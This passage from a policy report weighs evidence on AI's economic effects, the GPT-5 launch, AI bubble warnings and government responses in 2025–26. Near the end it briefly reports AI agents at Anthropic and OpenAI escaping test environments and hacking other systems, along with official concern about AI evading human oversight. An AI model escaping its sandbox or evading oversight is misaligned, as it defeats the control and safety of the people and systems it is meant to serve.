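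In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The 2025 trial offers a rough way to correct the survey's figures. The developers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long as they would have without AI, but the true figure was 1.19, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated AI's value by as much, their estimated doubling was really a gain of about a third. The same correction turns their estimate of 1.3 for March 2025 into a loss of 13 per cent, close to what the trial measured at about that time. This is only a plausibility check, because the survey measured value rather than speed and covered different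 people, but it suggests that AI went from slowing some programmers down to helping them within about a year.

The 19 per cent slowdown was badly out of date by late 2026, but an official who told Parliament that AI had doubled programmers' productivity would be relying on the kind of self-assessment that the trial had shown to be wrong.

### Jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers.

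| Survey | More staff | Fewer staff | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 94.6 per cent |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 95.7 per cent |

Few British firms using AI say it has changed their staff numbers, but most of those that do report cuts. Among firms using AI to improve their operations in June 2026, 6 per cent reported fewer staff because of it, 1 per cent reported more, and 63 per cent reported no change.

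These surveys could miss a real decline. They give every firm equal weight, so a bank that cuts 2,000 jobs counts no more than a bakery that hires one person. A manager who stops recruiting graduates may also not attribute this to AI.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used American payroll records to track employment after ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by more than 10% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the exposed occupations did not show the same decline.

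AI is a plausible cause because it matches the textbook knowledge of new graduates better than the experience of older staff. But the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic could also have contributed. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of a company doing badly overall, but struggling firms may still have cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2025 study of the American labour market by the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the overall mix of occupations. Both findings can be right because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

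The Stanford result justified close monitoring and perhaps help for graduates. It did not show that mass unemployment had begun.

### Output per hour and labour's share of income

American workers produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years. Growth was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so it did not speed up as AI use spread.

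AI may still have contributed, since growth might have been lower without it, but nobody can observe that alternative. Companies also spend time and money reorganising before they benefit from AI, which can lower measured productivity at first. Some benefits are missing from the figures because free software has no market price, a problem the ONS is studying for its national accounts. But output per hour can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better machinery or firms closing their least productive branches.

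Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the same quarter. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. An economist would expect this if machines were replacing workers, because more of the income would go to the machines' owners.

The fall in labour's share of income is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. The share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and falling below 50 per cent has no special economic meaning. Heavy spending on AI can also lower the share without replacing anyone, because it raises the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. A fall caused by automation should be largest in the industries and firms that use AI most, but a national figure doesn't break the fall down by industry or firm.

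### What finance officials expected

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the independent forecasts used in government budgets, estimated in November 2025 that AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade.

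If the boost grew evenly from zero to 0.8 points over the ten years, output per hour would end up about 4 per cent higher than without AI, with three-quarters of the gain coming in the last five years. That would be very welcome in a country with weak growth, but it is far less than we would expect from machines that can do most jobs.

The OBR was also more cautious than business executives. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years. That is about four times the gain that the OBR's upper figure implies for the first three years of its forecast, on the same assumption. The executives also expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent. Executives predicted these changes even though nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three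 years.

British ministers spoke more grandly than the OBR but did not contradict it. Donelan agreed in 2024 that language models would change the world about as much as the internet had, and in January 2025 the technology ministry published a plan to embed AI across the economy. The internet also took many years to raise productivity, so both statements are compatible with the OBR's view. The OBR's expected timing is harder to reconcile with the Government Office for Science's scenario in which AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030, though that scenario was meant to help the government prepare and was not a forecast.

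The American government's language moved furthest from the data. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The headline of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he had inaugurated the "era" of Super Intelligence. In the Census survey covering that day, 24.6 per cent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau then had to change its question to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share in the next survey was 24.2 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference to how businesses answered.

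### Capability forecasts and claims of upheaval

A capability forecast doesn't cover how quickly firms adopt AI, so weak productivity growth cannot refute it. The productivity figures also mostly reflect what firms did with much weaker systems than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at the very end of the quarter they cover. The Census Bureau had finished asking its latest employment questions in February.

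The statistics can, however, test the claim that AI is about to overturn the economy. Anyone who predicted in early 2025 that AI would cause mass unemployment or a surge in growth by the end of 2026 should have expected far more than 2 per cent of firms to report job cuts, and productivity growth well above 2.1 per cent. Neither happened, which is strong evidence against that prediction. It is much weaker evidence against a prediction of upheaval in 2030, because most people would expect similar figures in 2026 whether or not that upheaval was coming.

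The pace of adoption gives a rough idea of how long AI's economic effects could stay small. The share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points between late December 2025 and early October 2026, or nine points a year. If that continues, the share will reach 50% in the second half of 2029, and many of those businesses will use AI only lightly. Large companies are adopting it faster and employ most people, so the effects could come sooner. An official who expected sweeping economic change by 2027 needed a reason beyond better test scores to think that firms would suddenly adopt AI several times as fast.

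## The reception of GPT-5 and warnings of an AI bubble

In the second half of 2025, two events led many people to think that AGI was further away than AI companies had suggested. On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many users were disappointed. Two months later, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that AI companies' shares might fall sharply. Both events were better evidence about products and share prices than about how quickly AI was improving.

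### A badly managed launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations. He compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said GPT-5 was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. He also called it a significant step towards AGI, though he admitted it could not keep learning after release, which he thought an AGI should be able to do.

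In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" covered both a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length, and software called a router chose between them. The router broke down on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models that many people liked, and after complaints it brought one back for paying customers.

In *GPT-5* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that the improvement over its previous models was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he thought at least two of the three main versions of GPT-5 were the best of their kind, and worried that the launch would mislead officials in Washington into thinking progress had stalled.

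The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* asked how anyone could trust a company with AGI if it could not manage a product launch. This is a reasonable question about OpenAI's competence, but a company can handle a launch badly no matter how far away AGI is.

### What tests of GPT-5 measured

METR estimated that GPT-5's time horizon for 50 per cent success was about two hours and 17 minutes, with a plausible range of roughly one to four and a half hours.

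GPT-5's estimated horizon of 137 minutes was slightly ahead of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best model in early August would have had a horizon of about 85 minutes. If they had doubled every 165 days, which was METR's estimate for the period since 2023 before it revised its tasks, that model's horizon would have been about 100 minutes. The uncertainty range for GPT-5 included both figures. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR wrote that AI capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

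GPT-5 still felt like a small step because people compared it with models that were only weeks or months old. The previous best, xAI's Grok 4, had come out a month earlier with a horizon of an hour and 50 minutes, so GPT-5 improved on it by only a quarter. The gain at an 80 per cent success rate was similar, from 20 minutes to 25.

The comparison with earlier generations is much more favourable. METR put GPT-3's horizon at nine seconds and GPT-4's at a few minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 20 to 40 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By this measure, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but users had already received most of that improvement through the models released in between.

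GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether scaling had stopped working. One outside observer guessed from its price and speed that it was about the same size as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4.1. If so, GPT-5 was not an attempt at a much bigger model, and its results could not show how well one would perform.

Anyone who had thought a sudden leap was possible that summer, such as Ryan Greenblatt, had good reason to move their AGI forecast somewhat later.

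### What Sacks and Krishnan concluded

Two White House advisers went much further. One was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI. He posted a long statement the weekend after the launch, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it with approval.

Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to the prediction of a "rapid take-off" in which one company's AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He observed that the leading models were performing about equally well, overtaking one another with each release and specialising in different kinds of work. He did not deny that AI was improving strongly. Fortune reported that he called the situation "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold.

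Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

Sacks has so far been right about competition. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had models of similar ability, and each led on different tests. But close competition in 2025 could not refute predictions of a later take-off. Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted one for 2027, so they too expected that AI could not yet take over its own development in 2025. METR later found that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic, which also makes self-improvement harder to dismiss.

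Krishnan's claim is weaker because it relied heavily on one product. A commenter called Prinz replied that OpenAI could have given the name "GPT-5" to o3, a reasoning model it had released four months earlier, or to the unreleased model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The state of AI would have been the same, but the launch would probably have looked far more impressive.

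Bayes' rule shows roughly how much a disappointing launch should have changed an official's forecast. Suppose an official gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, as Metaculus forecasters had in late 2024. If a launch like GPT-5's was twice as likely if AGI would not arrive by then as if it would, the official should have lowered that probability to 14 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would have required the launch to be 33 times as likely, which is implausible given how often companies botch launches.

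Later models soon made the advisers' confidence look premature. That November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend, in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about four hours and 49 minutes on the same set of tasks. By November 2026, the longest horizon, measured on a newer set, was about a working week.

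None of this proves that AGI was imminent in August 2025. AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it had not arrived 16 months later, so Krishnan may have been right about the date, but he was wrong to treat the question as settled.

It is harder to say whether the advisers' view affected policy. The White House published its AI Action Plan two weeks before GPT-5 came out, so the launch cannot explain why the plan does not mention AGI. Critics accused von der Leyen of trusting company heads' promises, but the episode shows that officials can also overreact towards scepticism. Krishnan treated one company's failure to keep its promises as proof about the whole field.

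### The warnings of October 2025

A share is overvalued when its price is higher than the company's likely profits justify. A bubble is a large and widespread overvaluation, usually sustained by people who buy because they expect prices to keep rising. Economists often disagree about whether one exists until it has burst.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, judged in October 2025 that the risk of a "sharp market correction" had increased. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), share prices appeared stretched on several measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, made up nearly 30 per cent of its value, the highest share in 50 years.

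On 8 October, the day the Bank published this warning, the IMF's managing director gave a similar one. In *Opportunity in a Time of Change*, Georgieva (2025) said prices were "heading toward levels we saw during the bullishness about the internet" 25 years earlier. A week later the IMF published a more detailed analysis in its *Global Financial Stability Report*. Dawat Media 24's *IMF Warns of AI Investment Bubble* reported that the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the growth in AI investment with the growth in internet investment during the dot-com years. Reportify's *IMF's Adrian* (2025) quotes Tobias Adrian, a senior IMF official, on how overvalued shares were in each period.

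| Measure | October 2025 | Dot-com period |
|---|---|---|
| American share prices relative to ten years of past earnings | Close to a 25-year high | Comparable at the peak |
| S&P 500 price relative to the next year's expected earnings | 25 times | Higher |
| IMF estimate of overvaluation | About 10 per cent | About 20 per cent |
| Technology sector's share of the S&P 500 | 35 per cent | Similar |
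| Growth in AI or internet investment, as a share of US GDP | Less than 0.4 per cent since 2022 | 1.2 per cent from 1995 to 2000 |

Of the first two measures, the one based on ten years of past earnings makes any fast-growing company look expensive. The one based on next year's expected earnings is fairer to such a company, but it relies on analysts who may share the general optimism. If profits came in a fifth below their forecasts, the ratio of 25 would really have been about 31.

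The IMF estimated that shares were overvalued, but only half as much as in the late 1990s. Using its models, it judged that strong earnings and other economic conditions justified unusually high prices, though not as high as investors were paying. It was more worried about concentration. Seven technology companies made up a third of the S&P 500, so a disappointment at a few firms could hurt almost anyone with a pension invested in American shares.

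The American economy had also come to depend on this spending. The IMF calculated that investment in information-processing equipment, a rough measure of spending on data centres, had contributed about 57 per cent of American growth since the end of 2024. In the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025), officials listed the AI boom as one of four main risks to the world economy. Rugaber reported in *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’* (2025) that the IMF had at the same time raised its forecast for American growth.

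In a speech on 17 October, republished by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), Georgieva spoke of AI's "genuine potential" but warned that optimism about it "risks becoming complacency". The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) says that AI could transform the economy, which might justify the prices, but that this outcome is uncertain.

### From share prices to debt

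Gourinchas thought a crash in AI shares was possible but unlikely to cause a general financial crisis. "We're not seeing enormous links from the debt channel," he said in an interview reported by BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. Shareholders lose money when shares fall, but losses on debt can spread to banks and other lenders when borrowers cannot repay, as happened in 2008.

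This reassurance soon became less convincing. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected large technology firms to fund about half of their share with outside money, mostly by borrowing, according to Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot-com bubble*. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) for that month described many valuations as "materially stretched".

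AI shares kept rising in 2026. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed part of the rise to good earnings, but found that prices had become even more stretched on some measures and that hedge funds were borrowing much more to buy shares. The Bank called the pace of AI investment unprecedented. At that point it saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow.

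Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that by 1 October the Bank of England was drawing attention to about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker can then report $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything.

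According to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The Bank had also come to think that AI companies' demand for capital might be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

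The Bank was therefore right to worry in October 2025 about what would happen if expectations changed, though it gave no date or probability for a crash. An investor who sold immediately in response would have missed a further year of gains, since the technology-heavy Nasdaq index did not reach its record until 6 October 2026. Like the British AI scenarios, the warning is better judged as a reason to prepare.

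### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's accounts contain evidence for both optimists and sceptics. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Very few companies of that size have grown so fast, and customers would not pay this much for something they found useless.

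OpenAI said it was growing rapidly, but its annual revenue rate had barely changed in two months. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, and it spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar it received.

Two flat months are weak evidence that demand has peaked, because customers may be switching between suppliers or waiting for a new model. Comparisons also depend on how revenue is counted. Newspapers widely reported a figure of $70 billion in September, but Axios later explained that this had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full. A reader who compared it directly with an unadjusted figure would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's revenue had collapsed.

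A company can lose money because too few people want its product or because it is spending heavily on the next one, so OpenAI's losses do not show whether its models are improving. Investors need to know which explanation is right, but an official trying to forecast AI's abilities can learn much more by testing the models.

### Why a bubble can form around a technology that works

Altman himself used the word "bubble" in August 2025, and technology shares fell. That October, Fortune reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had spoken of an "industrial bubble" but insisted that the investment in AI would prove worthwhile. These two claims are compatible, because a bubble means that people have paid too much for something, even if it is extremely useful.

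The dot-com crash is the best-known example. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Over the same period, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to about 60 per cent. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent, yet online shopping kept growing and Amazon became one of the world's largest companies. An investor who predicted in 1999 that the internet would change how people shopped was right about the technology but could still have lost most of their money.

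One reason is that investors who are right about an invention can still be wrong about who will profit from it. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition will push prices down and customers will get most of the benefit. The close competition that Sacks welcomed therefore makes it harder for any one company to justify a very high share price.

Investors can also be wrong about timing. If they want a return of 10 per cent a year, a profit of $100 due in five years is worth about $62 today. If the profit arrives five years later than expected, it is worth only $39. A five-year delay can cut the value of a company by more than a third, even if everything its founders promised eventually happens. People who expect AGI disagree by well over five years about when it will arrive.

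A crash could still slow technical progress. AI companies need new funding to buy more computing power, and frightened investors may refuse to provide it. Old chips would remain useful for a while, as the cables laid during the dot-com boom did, but chips become outdated much sooner than cables. Officials who expect rapid progress should therefore allow for funding running out, but also remember that existing models would still work after a crash.

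### What share prices can reveal about AGI

High share prices show that many investors are betting their own money on AI companies earning much more in future. That is better evidence than enthusiasm from people with no money at stake. But a share price combines expectations about AI's abilities, adoption, competition, regulation and interest rates, and officials cannot easily separate them.

The same share price can reflect very different forecasts of AGI. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $1,000 if AGI arrived by 2030 and the company kept all the profits from it, and nothing if AGI had not arrived by then. A price of $200 could mean that investors see a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 and expect the company to keep all the profits, or that they see an 80 per cent chance and expect rivals to take three-quarters of the profits.

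Advances in AI can also make AI shares fall. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently trained very cheaply. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. In October, the Bank's committee listed both disappointing progress and "conceptual breakthroughs" among the things that could push prices down.

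The fall in share prices in November 2026 had little to do with what AI could do. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 per cent after the Democrats' election gains led investors to expect tougher scrutiny of AI and data centres. Nvidia fell 9 per cent and its rival AMD 17 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The sharpest losses were at companies involved in building AI data centres, according to Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (2026) reported that American shares had their best day since April 2025 on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive, but remained $5 trillion below their peak.

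Election results and an executive's return can move share prices, but they don't change how well a model does mathematics. Someone who judged AI progress by the Nasdaq that month would have concluded that it was going backwards, even though a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis and METR reported much longer time horizons.

Interest rates might be a slightly better guide than share prices. People who expected AGI to make them much richer would have less reason to save, and companies would want to borrow more, so rates adjusted for inflation should rise. The Bank has seen some upward pressure of this kind, but it linked this to companies' need for money to build data centres, which they can do without expecting AGI. Energy prices had also pushed up the cost of borrowing.

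### Different messages from the same state

In January 2025, Britain's technology ministry published its plan to spread AI across the economy. That October, a Bank of England committee warned that investors might be paying too much for AI companies. The Bank is part of the British state but independent of ministers. A Treasury official attended the committee's meeting but had no vote.

Both messages could be right, because the ministry wanted people to use AI, while the Bank was asking what would happen if investors had overestimated the profits. In July 2026 the Bank itself warned about the prices of AI shares and also reported that rapid advances in AI had made cyberattacks on banks more dangerous. In November its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that AI investment was helping the British economy but that investors might be counting on gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes'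 *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

The American messages are harder to reconcile. In August 2025, one of President Trump's advisers declared that the notion of imminent AGI had been effectively disproved. Thirteen months later, Trump announced the "era" of Super Intelligence. AI had improved enormously by then, which could justify a change of mind, but the administration offered no forecast or test with the new name to show what it now believed.

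Mixed messages do harm when one office's plans are exposed to a risk that another office has identified. A ministry that expects private companies to pay for new data centres needs a plan in case their lenders withdraw. Finance ministries have a similar problem. The Bank reported in July 2026 that investors expected AI-driven growth to help governments manage their debts. If those investors lose faith in AI's profits, governments could face higher borrowing costs just as the companies they were relying on stop building.

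## What governments spent, built and legislated

Before 2026, governments' budgets, staffing and laws mostly did not show that they expected AGI within a few years. Some ministers spoke of very powerful AI arriving soon, but their governments spent modest sums preparing for it, while far more money, most of it private, went into data centres. In 2026 Britain, the United States and the EU all took stronger action, often after something had gone wrong.

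### Britain's spending on testing

Britain announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023 and that November turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the aim was to keep progress in AI from catching the UK and the world "off guard". No AI system had caused a major disaster by then, so officials were acting on what they expected.

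The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million a year, which is enough for a serious laboratory but very little for a state. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, spends that much in less than two hours, based on its 2025–26 budget of about £320 billion (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). The £655 million that Britain spent preparing for the 2009 flu pandemic would fund the institute for almost ten years.

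These sums are hard to reconcile with what some ministers said. Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, predicted that AGI would arrive before the 2029 election, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026). The magazine also quoted Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who wrote that a government that really expected AGI this decade "would be treating it like a national emergency".

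By Law's test, the British government did not share Kyle's expectation, even if ministers were repeating the industry's predictions. A cabinet that did would at least have tried to make sure AI companies could get electricity. Instead, ministers left AI out of the energy-intensive industries in their industrial strategy and did not give data centres priority for grid connections. In February 2026 the country was on course to miss its 2030 target for AI computing capacity.

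Law's test can be unfair, though, because a government may believe in a danger and still have little worth spending money on. In the earlier example, spending £100 million to halve a £10 billion loss was worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent, so a government would spend the same amount whether it put the probability at 3 per cent or 60. If another £1 billion would prevent only a further 5 per cent of the loss, or £500 million, even a government certain of AGI should not spend it.

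British ministers still had useful things to buy. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. Officials could not have run these schemes with the AI of 2023, but they could have spent more on finding and fixing such weaknesses by older methods.

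### Data centres and adoption

By February 2026 the government had announced five "AI growth zones" for data centres, with £36.2 billion of promised private investment. That is more than 500 times what the AI Security Institute receives in a year, but the comparison exaggerates how much the government prioritised data centres, because companies will provide the money over several years. The promised investment is better evidence of what investors expected than of what ministers did. The government's own £500 million fund for British AI companies had not yet invested anything.

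The European Commission's €20 billion gigafactory programme was moving slowly. In the United States, private companies were building on a scale that neither Britain nor the EU could match. The Spectator reported that individual companies were working on about ten data centres of 5 gigawatts each. Each would have nearly three times the combined capacity of all data centres operating in Britain in 2025.

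Governments have many reasons unrelated to AGI to want data centres, so a politician could support them while thinking AGI is a century away. One reason is jobs, and the growth zone in Scotland was supposed to bring 3,400. Another is the risk of relying on foreign suppliers, who might turn off key technology in a crisis, as an American guest warned at a dinner attended by a minister and Labour strategists.

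Britain carried out its plan to spread AI much better than it had kept its 2021 promise of horizon scanning. A January 2026 audit found that the government had delivered 75 per cent of the proposals in its AI Opportunities Action Plan within about a year. Even so, one part of the state sometimes held back another. Ministers recommended software that transcribes doctors' consultations, but NHS England then told family doctors not to use it because it needed more testing.

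### The October budget

Britain considerably increased its spending on AI security in October 2026. City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the whole package for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. The table lists the main items, most of which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had announced four days earlier.

| Measure | Amount |
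|---|---|
| Detecting and countering biological threats, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies | £60 million extra |
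| Unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls | £40 million |
| Cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million |
| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year |

The extra money for the AI Security Institute equals nearly two years of its existing funding. EconoTimes calculated in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) that two-thirds of the money itemised before the budget would go to security.

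Most of these measures would make sense even if AGI never arrived. Criminals were already using AI to attack computer networks, and a laboratory that detects dangerous pathogens is useful whether they come from nature, a person or a machine. The package is therefore good evidence that ministers were worried about AI in 2026, but weak evidence that they expected AGI.

Ministers had other motives. They had long presented safety as part of their plan for economic growth. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the technology ministry linked the "reset" to its new blueprint for AI (DSIT, 2025). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the promised prosperity was impossible unless Britain could reduce AI's risks. A minister who cared only about investment could therefore have supported the institute.

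Companies can influence spending too. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is putting in. The credits may be very useful, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But they make a public laboratory dependent on two of the companies whose products worry the government, and they may make some projects look more attractive to the Treasury than others.

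Budget dates also make it hard to tell when officials changed their minds, because a minister who became alarmed in August might have had to wait until October for new money. The government also had little money to spare. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that Britain will pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than officials expected in the spring, about 20 times the entire AI package.

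### American and European action

The US government's actions went further than its language. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that President Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax. The White House had also reportedly told other G20 members to avoid new global regulation. But earlier in the year, the same administration had taken perhaps the most drastic step of any of the three governments.

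In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies have reason to comply with voluntary requests from a government that can take their best models off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this arrangement as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

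These steps cost taxpayers very little, so anyone looking only at the federal budget would miss them. They are also hard to interpret. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast, a test or an incident prompted it.

The EU passed its AI Act before the incidents of 2026. Since 2 August the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The Act itself set the August date, so the timing does not show that officials had become more worried.

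The Commission's next step was a response to incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It could move this quickly because the law was already in place. But The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers these tests. If they are right, the EU prepared early but left out the stage of development at which these incidents happened.

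### The British measures of 12 October

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He did not define superintelligence or say how he knew this. He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, a beginning he called "insufficient to the scale of the challenge".

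His written statement to Parliament that day was much more modest. The government would use AI to strengthen more departments' computer defences and was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such a plan is difficult because an incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers were also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, should cover near misses and AI systems that evade human oversight.

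A government that believed it was entering an age of superintelligence should have had more than the first steps of an emergency plan. Critics could therefore call the speech an overcorrection and the plan late.

Narayan mentioned the "extraordinary predictions" that AI companies and their employees had recently made to the public. In one of these, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ahmed reported that Coxon's post had 175 million views. Narayan told Ahmed that he took such warnings seriously and that testing was "clearly insufficient", but he was sceptical that AI threatened human existence and more concerned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He was treating the warnings as a reason to prepare without accepting the most extreme of them, which is the right approach under the cost-loss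 argument.

Incidents had also put pressure on ministers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked calls for regulation to security incidents during testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Burnham's statement

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, went further on 30 November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records his view that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

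- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This was quite a change, because by his own account he had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all.

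Burnham relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Their main conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They thought AI that improves itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", and saw no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

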